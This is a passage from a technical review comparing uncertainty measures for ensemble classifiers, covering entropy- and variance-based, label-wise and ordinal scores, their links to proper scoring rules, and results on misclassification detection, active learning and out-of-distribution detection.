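Meeting A5 has a drawback that Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call boundary suppression. The variance of a probability with mean μ cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). If the members give a class an average probability of 0.01, that class adds at most 0.0099 to the EU of bin-var, however strongly the members disagree about it.

Suppose nine of ten members give a rare class a probability of zero and the tenth gives it 0.1. The mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0009. A common class has the same variance if half the members give it 0.47 and half give it 0.53. Disagreement about whether a class is possible at all seems more significant than a small difference around one half, but bin-var scores them equally.

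Toure and Stephens propose dividing each class's variance by twice its mean probability. The weighting comes from a second-order approximation to entropy, and the sum over classes approximates mutual information. In the example, the rare class now scores 0.045 and the common one 0.0009, a ratio of 50 to 1. The new score breaks A5, which Toure and Stephens present as the mechanism that corrects the suppression. A measure that doesn't depend on where the probabilities lie cannot compensate for how little room they have to vary near zero.

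The approximation is least accurate where the correction is largest. For the rare class in the example, the exact contribution to mutual information is 0.023, about half of the approximate score. Toure and Stephens check for this by measuring how lopsided the members' probabilities are, and treat values above 0.3 as a warning; here the value is 2.7. Bin-ent needs no approximation and already scores the rare class higher than the common one, at 0.0235 against 0.0018.

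The main test shows why rare classes can matter. It pooled 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic eye disease on a four-step scale whose top two grades require treatment. A Bayesian neural network made 30 random passes over each image, which serve as the ensemble members. The aim was to refer doubtful images to a doctor so that few dangerous cases would pass as safe. Using the new score for the dangerous grades lowered the risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance baselines. Part of the gain over mutual information comes from the list of dangerous grades, which the new score uses and mutual information does not.

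### Attributing uncertainty to single classes

The retina test requires a separate uncertainty for each class, which a single total cannot provide. Sale and colleagues made the same practical case for measuring one class at a time. Their 2024 paper illustrates it with whole-body PET/CT scans of 1,014 patients, about half of whom had lymphoma, melanoma or lung cancer. They cut the scans into 96,000 two-dimensional images and trained an ensemble of neural networks to tell the three cancers and healthy patients apart.

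In one image, melanoma had low AU and negligible EU, so the ensemble's estimate for that class looked trustworthy. Lung cancer and lymphoma both had high AU and high EU. The image showed several tumours, not all of them near the lungs, so the ensemble could plausibly confuse these two diagnoses. A hospital could respond by having an expert label more scans of both diseases. With only a total EU, it would not know which classes needed more data and might pay for labels in all of them.

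Sale and colleagues also tested whether extra data for the most uncertain class reduces its EU. They trained an ensemble on 10% of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found the class with the highest average EU under bin-var. As training continued, they kept replacing examples of that class with new ones, without changing the class's size. Its EU fell by 58%, compared with an average of 37% for the other classes. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, they started with 0.5% of the data, and the falls were 79% and 39%.

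The results are in the expected direction, but the experiment has no control in which another class received the new examples. EU could fall furthest in the class where it was highest, and it also fell in the other classes, which received no new examples, so some of the difference may not be due to the new examples.

Per-class scores also allow classes to be weighted by importance, as the 2023 version does for variance. With three classes, doubling the third class's weight moves the most uncertain prediction from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). A4 then no longer holds, because the even prediction is no longer the most uncertain. Sale and colleagues consider this desirable.

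However, ordinary entropy, like label-wise measures, can show which classes are behind a high EU. Toure and Stephens point out that mutual information is already a sum over classes, so each class's term gives its contribution, but these contributions also shrink towards zero for rare classes.

An OOD detector still needs one number per input, and summing the per-class scores provides it. Sale and colleagues aimed to show that these sums are competitive with entropy, not better, and their tests on images broadly support this.

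### Losing the order again

Label-wise measures avoid the assumption of equal distances because they don't use distance. For each class k, they only distinguish k from not k, so a neighbouring class and one at the far end of the scale count the same. Reordering the classes doesn't change the sum, so bin-var is 0.5 for both A and B.

Haas and Hüllermeier conclude that the one-class-at-a-time approach suits nominal classes but not ordered ones. On a credit scale, bin-var treats a split between poor and fair the same as a split between poor and excellent. It still uses variance, but it loses the sensitivity to distance that made variance attractive for ordered classes. Yes/no questions can account for the order of the scale if they ask about a range of classes instead of a single one, as in "is the rating above fair?"

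## The case for measures that respect the order of the classes

A lender who hesitates between rating an applicant poor and fair can be wrong by only one step. Hesitating between poor and excellent is worse, because the rating could then be wrong by four steps. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Uncertainty quantification in ordinal classification* that the second case should count as more uncertain.

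They also argue that the most uncertain prediction on an ordered scale is an equal split between its two ends, rather than an even spread over all the classes. The expected size of the mistake supports this. If all five credit ratings are equally likely, a lender who picks the middle one is off by 1.2 steps on average. If only poor and excellent are possible, and equally likely, every choice is off by 2 steps on average. But the comparison reverses if only exact matches count, because the best guess is right one time in five under the even spread and one time in two under the split. So the argument for respecting order holds only where larger mistakes are worse.

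### Building scores from the cuts

A scale with K classes has K − 1 cuts between neighbouring classes, and each cut gives a yes/no question. On the credit scale, the four questions are whether the rating is above poor, above fair, above good and above very good. Together, the answers identify the rating. For example, a good rating gives yes, yes, no, no. Researchers had long used such questions to build classifiers for ordered classes. In the July 2025 paper that compares all six measures, Haas and Hüllermeier use the questions to split uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

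This requires no new classifier, because the probability of each answer follows from the K class probabilities. Let F_m(k) be the total probability that member m gives to classes 1 to k, and let F̄(k) be its average over the M members. The ensemble's probability that the class is above cut k is then 1 − F̄(k). With h again standing for the entropy of a yes/no question, ord-ent is:

- TU = Σ_k h(F̄(k))
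- AU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k h(F_m(k))
- EU = TU − AU

Ord-var replaces the entropy of each question with its variance:

- TU = Σ_k F̄(k) (1 − F̄(k))
- AU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k F_m(k) (1 − F_m(k))
- EU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k (F_m(k) − F̄(k))²

All these sums over k run from 1 to K − 1. With two classes there is only one cut, so ord-ent equals ent and ord-var equals var.

On input A, the average prediction is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so F̄(1) is 1/2 and F̄(2) is 1. The probability is split evenly at the first cut, which contributes 0.693 to ord-ent and 0.25 to ord-var. All of it lies below the second cut, which contributes nothing. On B, the average prediction is (1/2, 0, 1/2), so the probability is split evenly at both cuts and both scores are twice those on A. On C, F̄(1) is 1/3 and F̄(2) is 2/3, so each cut contributes 0.637 to ord-ent and 0.222 to ord-var.

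The total uncertainties under all six measures are:

| Measure | A: (1/2, 1/2, 0) | B: (1/2, 0, 1/2) | C: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Higher of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ent | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.099 | C |
| bin-ent | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.910 | C |
| bin-var | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | C |
| var | 0.25 | 1 | 0.667 | B |
| ord-ent | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.273 | B |
| ord-var | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.444 | B |

Var, ord-ent and ord-var rank B above C, and the other three measures do the reverse. This pattern doesn't depend on whether the base is entropy or variance. Under EU, var, ord-ent and ord-var are also the only measures that separate A from B.

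The ordinal measures also avoid a weakness of var, whose EU is zero whenever the members have the same mean class. In the earlier example, one member predicts (0, 1, 0) and the other (1/2, 0, 1/2). Their probabilities at the two cuts are (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), so they disagree at both. The EU is 0.432 with ord-ent and 0.125 with ord-var. With either measure, the EU is zero only if all members agree at every cut, which means their predictions are identical.

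### Three ways to count distance

The three variance measures have a simple relationship. Draw two classes, Y and Y′, independently from the same prediction. Then:

- bin-var = the probability that Y and Y′ differ
- ord-var = half the average of |Y − Y′|
- var = half the average of (Y − Y′)²

The result for bin-var follows from its formula, as the previous section noted. For ord-var, the distance |Y − Y′| equals the number of cuts that lie between the two draws. Cut k lies between them if one draw is at or below k and the other is above it. Either draw can be the lower one, and each case has probability F(k)(1 − F(k)), where F(k) is the prediction's total probability for classes 1 to k. Summing over the cuts gives an average distance of 2 Σ_k F(k)(1 − F(k)), which is twice ord-var.

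For var, let μ be the mean class and write Y − Y′ as (Y − μ) − (Y′ − μ). Squaring this gives (Y − μ)² + (Y′ − μ)² − 2(Y − μ)(Y′ − μ). Each squared term averages to the variance, and the product term averages to zero because the draws are independent, so the average of (Y − Y′)² is twice the variance.

On B, the two draws differ half the time, and when they do, they are two classes apart. The average distance is 1 and the average squared distance is 2, so ord-var is 0.5 and var is 1, as in the table.

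Bin-var ignores how far apart the draws are, ord-var counts the distance, and var counts its square. On the five-step credit scale, bin-var gives an equal split between poor and excellent the same score as an equal split between poor and fair. The first split scores 4 times as high as the second under ord-var and 16 times as high under var. Ord-ent also gives a ratio of 4, because the ensemble is evenly split at four cuts instead of one.

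Var squares distances from the mean, which makes it sensitive to small probabilities at the far end of the scale. Suppose one prediction gives poor 0.9 and excellent 0.1, and another spreads its probability evenly over the three lowest ratings. Var is higher for the first (1.44 against 0.667), while ord-var is higher for the second (0.444 against 0.36). Choosing between the measures therefore means judging whether a one-in-ten chance of a four-step error matters more than uncertainty among neighbouring ratings.

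The ordinal measures also score the even prediction closer to their maximum than var does. With five equally likely classes, var reaches 50% of its maximum, ord-var 80% and ord-ent 85%. In heat maps for three classes, Haas and Hüllermeier found the same order, with the ordinal measures between var and the measures that treat the even prediction as most uncertain. They hypothesised that this middle position would help detect both mistakes that miss the exact class and mistakes that miss by a long way.

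The identity also shows that ord-var assumes equal distances between neighboring classes, which is the main objection to var. In their May 2025 comparison, Haas and Hüllermeier write that measures built from cumulative probabilities do not make this assumption. That is true of each cut separately, since whether a rating is above "fair" does not depend on distances. But ord-var gives every cut the same weight, and the resulting sum is half the average distance between classes numbered 1 to K.

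Assuming equal gaps between classes does less harm in ord-var than in var. If the gap between the second and third classes is really three times as wide as the others, an equal split between those two classes should score nine times as high under var as it does with equal gaps, but only three times as high under ord-var. The cuts can carry different weights, which amounts to choosing the gaps. Haas and Hüllermeier suggest giving the outermost cuts more weight where mistakes about the extreme classes are the most serious, though they test only the unweighted sum.

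### Surveys and retinal scans

Social scientists faced the same problem with questionnaires, where respondents choose from a scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Several of them proposed scores for how far respondents agree, which equal 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when half the answers lie at each end of the scale, and something in between when the answers are spread evenly. Haas and Hüllermeier treat a prediction's probabilities as shares of respondents and subtract these scores from 1 to measure uncertainty.

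Ord-var turns out to be one of them. A consensus score by Blair and Lacy adds up the squared distances of the cumulative probabilities from one half and divides by the largest possible sum, (K − 1)/4. Since F(1 − F) = 1/4 − (F − 1/2)², adding over the K − 1 cuts gives:

ord-var = (K − 1)/4 − Σ_k (F(k) − 1/2)²

Dividing by (K − 1)/4 leaves 1 minus Blair and Lacy's score. The constant factor does not change the ranking of inputs on a given dataset, so the two are the same detector. An older score by Leik uses absolute instead of squared distances from one half.

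Statisticians have proposed measures similar to Ord-ent. According to *Extended fractional cumulative past and paired phi-entropy measures* (2022), Klein and colleagues doubted in 2016 that a broad family of entropies measures dispersion, and introduced a cumulative version. Ord-ent also applies entropy to cumulative probabilities, over a finite number of ordered classes. *Development of Tools for the Classification of Peer Groups Geographies* (2023) notes that ordinal data still have no universally accepted measure of dispersion and proposes another index.

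Ordinal scores for ensembles appeared in medical imaging before Haas and Hüllermeier's work. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Reliable Classification*, de Vente, van Ginneken and colleagues (2023) trained five neural networks to grade age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, on a five-stage scale. Each retinal scan consists of many slices, and blinks, shadows or noise can spoil some of them. The method reduces the influence of slices on which the ensemble is uncertain, so that a few bad slices do not determine the diagnosis.

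They argue for using the order because it could improve detection, not because some mistakes are more serious than others. A difficult but ordinary slice usually leaves doubt between neighbouring stages, such as early and intermediate disease. An image artefact is likely to spread the doubt beyond neighbouring stages, so a slice with one should receive a much higher ordinal score. A detector could then discard spoiled slices while keeping hard cases that matter for the diagnosis. This is a hypothesis about how networks respond to artefacts, and the paper's results support it better for artificial artefacts than for real scans.

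The names in that paper can mislead, because its "ordinal variance" is not ord-var. The formulas correspond as follows:

| Name used by de Vente and colleagues | Measure in the present terms |
|---|---|
| ordinal entropy | TU of ord-ent |
| ordinal variance | EU of var |
| mean class variance | EU of bin-var, divided by K |

Their "ordinal variance" is the variance of the members' mean classes, so it is zero for the pair (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), even though the members disagree and ord-var is positive. Their comparison of ordinal entropy with ordinal variance doesn't isolate the effect of using entropy or variance, because it also switches from total to epistemic uncertainty and from a sum over cuts to a variance of means.

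### Finding mistakes

Haas and Hüllermeier designed the ordinal measures to find mistakes on familiar inputs, and most of the evidence for them comes from that task. Their May 2025 comparison used single models, whose uncertainty has no epistemic part. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the 23 tabular datasets and scored 14 uncertainty measures by PRR, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The measures included ent, var, ord-ent and ord-var, and simpler ones such as 1 minus the highest probability.

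Across exact hits, absolute error and squared error together, the measures that take the distance between classes into account significantly outperformed those that ignore it. On exact hits alone, the only significant difference was that one measure did worse than the rest. That measure responds only to predictions with more than one peak, and it often did little better than random rejection, so most of the predictions must have had a single peak. Taking distance into account still helped, so the ordinal measures separate narrow peaks from wide ones as well as picking out predictions divided between two distant classes.

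A second test used real decisions on goodwill claims, in which a carmaker chooses what share of a repair bill to pay. The classes run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and most decisions fall at one end or the other. The average PRRs over seven national markets, for parts and labour costs, were:

| Measure | Exact hits | Absolute and squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ent | 0.711 | 0.609 |
| ord-ent | 0.670 | 0.668 |
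| ord-var | 0.677 | 0.663 |
| var | 0.633 | 0.673 |

Entropy was ahead here on exact hits, probably because of polarised predictions. A prediction split between 0% and 100% has about an even chance of being exactly right, which is better than one spread over four neighbouring classes, yet var and the ordinal measures give the split a far higher uncertainty score. The averages probably count one market twice, since two of the seven have the same number of claims and identical results to four decimal places. The pattern does not depend on that market, because entropy also leads var on exact hits in every other market, though by very little in one.

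For a company, the gain from any reasonable measure may matter more than the differences between measures. In one market, the model matched human decisions on parts 82.1% of the time, and its average error was 9.4 percentage points. Sending the 10% of claims with the highest ord-var to human experts raised the match rate on the rest to 86.0% and cut the average error to 6.2 points.

In their July study, Haas and Hüllermeier switched to ensembles and tested the TU, AU and EU of all six measures. When they pooled the results across both misclassification and absolute error and across all three types of uncertainty, ord-var significantly outperformed each of the other five measures. On absolute error alone, ord-var, var and ord-ent beat the three measures that ignore distance, but there was again no significant difference on misclassification alone.

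Results for individual datasets show how much the averages hide. These are PRRs for TU with ensembles of gradient-boosted trees:

| Dataset | Classes | Misclassification: ent | ord-var | var | Absolute error: ent | ord-var | var |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 10 | 0.389 | 0.435 | 0.451 | 0.381 | 0.476 | 0.501 |
| CMC | 3 | 0.359 | 0.303 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.295 |
| Stocks Domain | 5 | 0.666 | 0.668 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.668 | 0.666 |
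| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 5 | 0.290 | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.188 | 0.123 | 0.111 |

CMC shows the expected trade-off, with entropy best at finding misses, var best at finding large misses, and ord-var in between. The measures that use distance are better at both tasks on Auto MPG and worse at both on the breast cancer data, though the latter dataset has only 194 rows and its PRRs vary by about 0.3 between test folds. On Stocks Domain, the two halves of the row are identical, which suggests that every mistake was one class off. Using distance then gives no advantage, and the measures perform almost equally.

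The strength of the overall result depends on pooling the scores for TU, AU and EU. For TU alone, the six measures did not differ significantly, although ord-var had the best average rank. For EU, both var and ord-var significantly beat the other four measures, and for AU only ord-var stood out. Pooling takes several scores from each dataset, and Haas and Hüllermeier observe that TU, AU and EU give highly correlated rejection curves. A significance test that treats correlated scores as separate evidence will make differences look more certain than they are. Still, ord-var also led with two other libraries for gradient-boosted trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, and the advantage of measures that use distance was even clearer with MLP ensembles.

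Haas and Hüllermeier attribute ord-var's lead to its position between var and ord-ent. Var puts so much weight on the ends of the scale that it does worse on exact hits, while ord-ent puts too little weight there to do as well on absolute error. Both weaknesses were more visible with XGBoost and CatBoost, where var and ord-ent fell behind. The explanation fits the results, but it came partly after them, and the criterion favours a compromise because it combines an error measure that ignores the distance between classes with one that counts it. For predictors that tend to make large errors, Haas and Hüllermeier recommend var instead.

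### Why the training loss should ignore the order

Haas and Hüllermeier found that training the classifier with a loss that penalises mistakes more the further they are from the true class in the order makes the uncertainty scores worse.

They give an example with three equally likely classes, for which cross-entropy favours the true probabilities, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). But suppose the loss is the distance from the true class, averaged over the predicted probabilities. Putting all the probability on class 1 or class 3 gives an expected loss of 1, and putting it all on class 2 gives 2/3. Any mixture falls between these values, so training favours (0, 1, 0). That is a sensible guess if distant mistakes are worse than near ones, but all six measures assign it zero uncertainty.

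Haas and Hüllermeier compared three types of ensemble trained with ordinal methods against four trained with ordinary cross-entropy. One ordinal method used a loss based on quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement score that penalises mistakes by their squared distance from the true class. Another used the squared earth mover's distance, which adds up the squared differences between predicted and actual cumulative probabilities. The third kept cross-entropy but replaced each label with a smooth distribution that peaks at the true class. The kappa loss did worst, but all three methods gave lower PRRs than ordinary cross-entropy with every uncertainty measure used, and most of the differences were significant.

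Averaged over the datasets, the earth mover's loss gave the best-calibrated probabilities and the lowest log loss. Its average gap between confidence and observed frequency was 0.017, compared with 0.040 for LightGBM, the tree library used in the main experiments. A model's probabilities can thus be accurate on average even when they rank its mistakes poorly.

Haas and Hüllermeier blame a bias towards predictions with a single, compressed peak. This bias may suit classes made by dividing up a continuous quantity, such as age groups, but it is harder to justify for human judgements. Haas makes the same point in a thesis on expert ratings, where the data often don't have the expected single peak. In the goodwill claims, for example, most decisions are at 0% or 100%.

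This explanation fits the kappa loss better than the earth mover's loss, whose expected value, like that of cross-entropy, is lowest at the true probabilities. A more likely problem with the earth mover's loss is that it hardly penalises small errors at the ends of the scale. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.98 for poor and 0.02 for excellent. A model that puts all the probability on poor incurs an extra expected loss of only 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016, whereas its log loss would be infinite as soon as one excellent borrower appeared. Training can easily lose these small probabilities, and without them var and the ordinal measures can't reflect the possibility of a large mistake.

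The result for smoothed labels is harder to interpret because the ensemble changed along with the labels. Its ten members were trained with different amounts of label smoothing rather than on different random rows. Their disagreement therefore partly reflected the choice of smoothing, which alone could make EU less informative.

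## The case for choosing the measure by the task

Each of the six uncertainty measures corresponds to a loss, a rule for penalizing a forecast once the true class is known. This loss need not be the one used in training, so a user can train a classifier with cross-entropy and measure its uncertainty with something other than entropy. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no measure is best in general and that users should choose the one that suits their task.

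### From a loss to a measure

Let ℓ(q, k) be the loss from forecasting q when the true class is k. If the classes occur with probabilities p, the expected loss is:

L(q, p) = Σ_k p(k) ℓ(q, k)

Let L(q, p) be the expected loss of forecast q when the true probabilities are p. A loss is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, so that L(p, p) ≤ L(q, p) for every q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. Let U(p) = L(p, p), the expected loss of a perfect forecast.

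Now suppose that one of the M members has the right probabilities, and that each is equally likely to be that member. The reading of TU, AU and EU as expected losses, introduced earlier in defence of entropy, then holds for any proper loss:

- **TU:** A forecaster who doesn't know which member is right expects a loss of (1/M) Σ_m L(q, p_m) from forecasting q. This equals L(q, p̄), because L is linear in the class probabilities. Since the loss is proper, the best forecast is p̄, and its expected loss is U(p̄).
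- **AU:** A forecaster who knows that member m is right forecasts p_m and expects a loss of U(p_m). The average over the members is AU.
- **EU:** The difference is the expected saving from learning which member is right.

Two 2024 papers developed this approach independently: *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, by Hofman and colleagues, and the later *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, by Kotelevskii and Panov.

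### The loss behind each measure

Ord-var comes from the ranked probability score, a loss for ordered classes. The score adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome at each of the K − 1 cuts between classes. The forecast at cut k is F_q(k), the total probability given to classes 1 to k. The outcome at cut k is 1 if the true class is k or lower and 0 if it is higher.

If the true probabilities are p, the outcome at a given cut is 1 with probability F_p and 0 otherwise. The expected loss at that cut is:

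F_p (1 − F_q)² + (1 − F_p) F_q² = F_p (1 − F_p) + (F_q − F_p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when F_q = F_p, so the loss is strictly proper. A perfect forecast has an expected loss of F_p(1 − F_p) at each cut, and the sum over cuts is ord-var. If p_m is the true distribution, forecasting the average instead of p_m adds (F̄ − F_m)² to the expected loss at each cut. Summing this over cuts and averaging over members gives the EU of ord-var.

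On input B, one member is certain of class 1 and the other of class 3, so F̄ is 1/2 at both cuts. Whichever member is right, the averaged forecast has a loss of 0.25 at each cut, so TU is 0.5. Knowing which member is right would reduce the loss to zero, so all of the TU is EU.

The other five measures follow in the same way from the losses below. The last two columns give the loss of the forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) when the true class is 2 or 3.

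| Measure | Loss | True class 2 | True class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ent | log loss | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| bin-ent | log loss summed over the K questions "is it class k?" | 4.017 | 4.017 |
| bin-var | Brier score: squared error of each class probability, summed | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| ord-ent | log loss summed over the cuts | 1.715 | 3.912 |
| ord-var | ranked probability score | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| var | squared distance of the class number from the forecast's mean | 0.49 | 2.89 |

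The first three losses give the forecast the same penalty whether the true class is next to the favoured one or at the far end, while the other three give a larger penalty when it is at the far end. Choosing a measure that takes class order into account therefore means choosing a loss that depends on the distance between classes.

Squared error, the loss behind var, also explains why var's EU can miss disagreement between ensemble members. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that the squared-error score is proper but not strictly proper. It depends on the forecast only through its mean, so if two members predict the same mean class, learning which one is right does not reduce the expected loss.

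The same loss can still give more than one measure of EU. The template compares each member with the average, but Kotelevskii and Panov also derive a version that compares every member with every other. With the Brier score, the pairwise version doubles EU and so ranks inputs the same way, but with log loss the ranking can change. On input A, each member gives zero probability to the other's class, so the pairwise version with log loss is infinite, while mutual information is 0.693.

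Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derive a third version by splitting a model's expected error into noise, bias and a generalised variance called Bregman information. For a convex function G, Bregman information is the average of G(X) minus G of the average X, which is the ordinary variance when G(x) = x². The template's EU has this form with G = −U. Their variance term is instead the Bregman information of transformed predictions, which for log loss means averaging the logarithms of the members' probabilities. This version is also infinite on A. Someone who has chosen log loss therefore still has to choose how to measure disagreement.

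### Abstaining and choosing what to label

The theoretical case for matching the measure to the task is clearest for selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. Hofman and colleagues rank the test inputs from least to most uncertain, compute the average loss over the first k inputs, and then average the results over all k. Inputs ranked earlier count in more of these averages, so the result is lowest when the inputs are in order of increasing expected loss. TU is the ensemble's estimate of that loss. If the estimate is accurate, the best score is therefore TU built from the same loss that the evaluation uses.

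If only misclassification matters, the matching loss is the zero-one loss, which is 1 when the predicted class is wrong and 0 when it is right. Its TU, which is not one of the six measures, is 1 minus the highest averaged probability. Its EU is the average gap between the probability each member gives its own top class and the probability that member gives the ensemble's top class. This EU is zero whenever all members have the same top class, even if one gives it a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6.

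Hofman and colleagues tested the advice with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, on two tabular datasets. The task in Covertype is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land, and in Poker Hand it is to predict the type of hand. The table shows the average losses (lower is better) when the random forests used total uncertainty (TU) to decide when to abstain.

| Dataset | Loss used in the evaluation | ent | bin-var | zero-one |
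|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Covertype | Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Covertype | zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Poker Hand | log | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| Poker Hand | Brier | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.290 |
| Poker Hand | zero-one | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.156 |

These results support the theory unevenly, although Hofman and colleagues say that they validate it. The zero-one measure did best on zero-one loss, as predicted. Entropy never did best, even on log loss, though it trailed there by far less than the variation between runs. On Brier loss, the matching measure did best on one dataset and was narrowly behind on the other.

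The choice between TU, AU and EU could matter more than the choice of loss. On Poker Hand, evaluated with zero-one loss, the zero-one measure gave 0.156 with TU, 0.193 with EU and 0.236 with AU.

The theory does not explain why ord-var is best at finding errors, because ord-var matches neither misclassification nor absolute error, the two losses used in that evaluation. For a model that predicts the median class, absolute error gives a TU of Σ_k min(F(k), 1 − F(k)). Apart from a constant factor, this is 1 minus Leik's older agreement score.

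A different score did best in active learning, in which a model selects the inputs for a human to label next. Hofman and colleagues trained small neural networks on six image datasets, including handwritten digits, blood cells and kidney tissue. They used dropout, which randomly switches off units, to get several predictions per image from one network. On MNIST, the digits dataset, they began with 100 labelled images. In each of 50 rounds, they added labels for the 100 images with the highest EU and trained the network again.

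The EU of the zero-one loss reduced the error rate with the fewest labels on the three datasets in the main comparison, and it also did well on the other three. Hofman and colleagues' explanation is that a label is most useful when plausible models disagree about the top class. Mutual information also responds to differences in confidence that leave the top class unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues originally used mutual information for this task, but they aimed to learn the model's parameters, not to lower the error rate.

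### Results on out-of-distribution images

For OOD detection, Hofman and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network, ResNet18, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. An ensemble of five such networks had the following AUROCs, using EU as the score:

| OOD images | ent (mutual information) | bin-var | zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: objects in 100 other classes | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365: scenes | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
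| SVHN: house numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The zero-one measure was the best for active learning but clearly the worst here, which is strong evidence that different tasks need different measures. But mutual information led bin-var by only 0.004 to 0.010, although mutual information also came first when Hofman and colleagues replaced the ensemble with dropout or with a Laplace approximation, which samples weights around those of a trained network.

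Mutual information also scored highest on ImageNet and Food101, and therefore in all 23 combinations of training data, OOD data and method. Some of the gaps on these two datasets were much larger. With dropout on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, mutual information scored 0.969 with house numbers as the OOD data, while bin-var scored 0.580. A likely reason is boundary suppression, which gets worse as more classes share the probability. If the members' probabilities all vary by the same percentage, spreading a prediction evenly over 100 classes instead of two makes bin-var's EU 50 times smaller but leaves mutual information roughly unchanged. The ImageNet and Food101 tests used single pretrained networks with dropout or Laplace sampling, so they don't show how large the gap would be for separately trained members.

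Hofman and colleagues suggest that mutual information does well because log loss penalises overconfidence, but this doesn't show why the score should separate these images. Mutual information's extra sensitivity to disagreement near 0 and 1 can also raise the scores of familiar inputs, so the effect on AUROC depends on which inputs have more of this disagreement.

They also warn against treating the result as universal, because the choice of OOD examples shapes the task and AUROC depends on both the quality of the measure and the kind of shift in the test. Haas and Hüllermeier found that entropy also performed better on tabular data, but the warning applies equally to their result because they used a single source of OOD inputs.

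*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also supports choosing the measure by the task. The highest class probability was better than mutual information for deciding when to abstain, while mutual information was more informative for detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution after training on CIFAR-100. However, the highest class probability corresponds to total uncertainty under zero-one loss, and mutual information is epistemic uncertainty under log loss. Because the scores differ in both the loss and the type of uncertainty, the comparison doesn't show which of the two matters.

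### A task without a loss on labels

The argument from losses does not extend directly to OOD detection, because the detector's job is to separate two groups of inputs and their labels play no part in its evaluation. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, state the optimal score for that job:

score(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

This likelihood ratio is how much more common an input is in the OOD data than in the ID data. Suppose one region of the input space contains 10% of the OOD inputs and 1% of the ID inputs, while another contains 20% and 5%. Flagging the first region catches ten percentage points of OOD inputs for each point of false alarms, and flagging the second catches only four, so a detector should flag the first region before the second. Flagging inputs from the highest ratio to the lowest catches the most OOD inputs at every false-alarm rate,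 so no other score has a higher AUROC.

This ratio does not include a loss on labels. The optimal detector for a set of loan applications would be the same whether their labels were credit ratings or repayment dates. But retraining the ensemble on different labels would generally change all six scores. Haas and Hüllermeier write that OOD detection is not inherently different for ordered classes, because it takes place mainly in the input space. Respecting the order may still help if it makes disagreement a better sign of unfamiliarity, but the derivation from losses gives no reason to expect this.

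EU is an indirect OOD signal even when an ensemble estimates it well. It shrinks as the training data grow, while the likelihood ratio does not. Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression problem in which they know the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. The optimal score for avoiding large errors rejects the noisy region. The score for avoiding errors a perfect model would not make rejects places where the fitted curve is wrong, and the optimal OOD score flags the region with few training points.

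This paper shares an author, Hüllermeier, with the 2025 paper by Hofman and colleagues, so it is the closest thing to a reply from that side. It accepts that OOD detection has a different target and concludes that detection results are a poor test of whether EU does what it should under the loss-based theory. In that theory, EU is an estimate of regret, the extra loss of a model's prediction compared with the best possible one.

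Paplhám and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 images. They treated each image's label distribution as its true class probabilities, which let them calculate the regret. They then ranked fourteen ways of producing uncertainty estimates, including ensembles and dropout, by how well EU identified high-regret images. Under log loss, the rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking by OOD detection performance was 0.18 for similar OOD images and 0.04 for dissimilar ones. Repeating the regret test with another random seed gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.93 with the first, so noise does not explain the low correlations.

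Regret rankings also depended on the choice of loss, with correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 between rankings under different losses. Those under Brier and zero-one loss agreed somewhat more with OOD detection, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.53. The tasks also agreed more on a dataset of faces with several age estimates each, where the correlations with OOD detection were 0.64 and 0.47. These experiments compare methods for producing predictions rather than the six measures on a fixed ensemble, so they cannot show whether entropy or variance is the better detector.

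A loss on labels becomes relevant again if the system must also avoid mistakes on familiar inputs. A lender might want to send a human both unfamiliar applications and those the model is likely to misclassify, and the likelihood ratio alone is then no longer optimal. But finding mistakes on ID inputs does not raise AUROC for OOD detection. For OOD detection alone, the choice among the six measures has to be based on experiments.

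## Does entropy or variance detect better, and does class order help?

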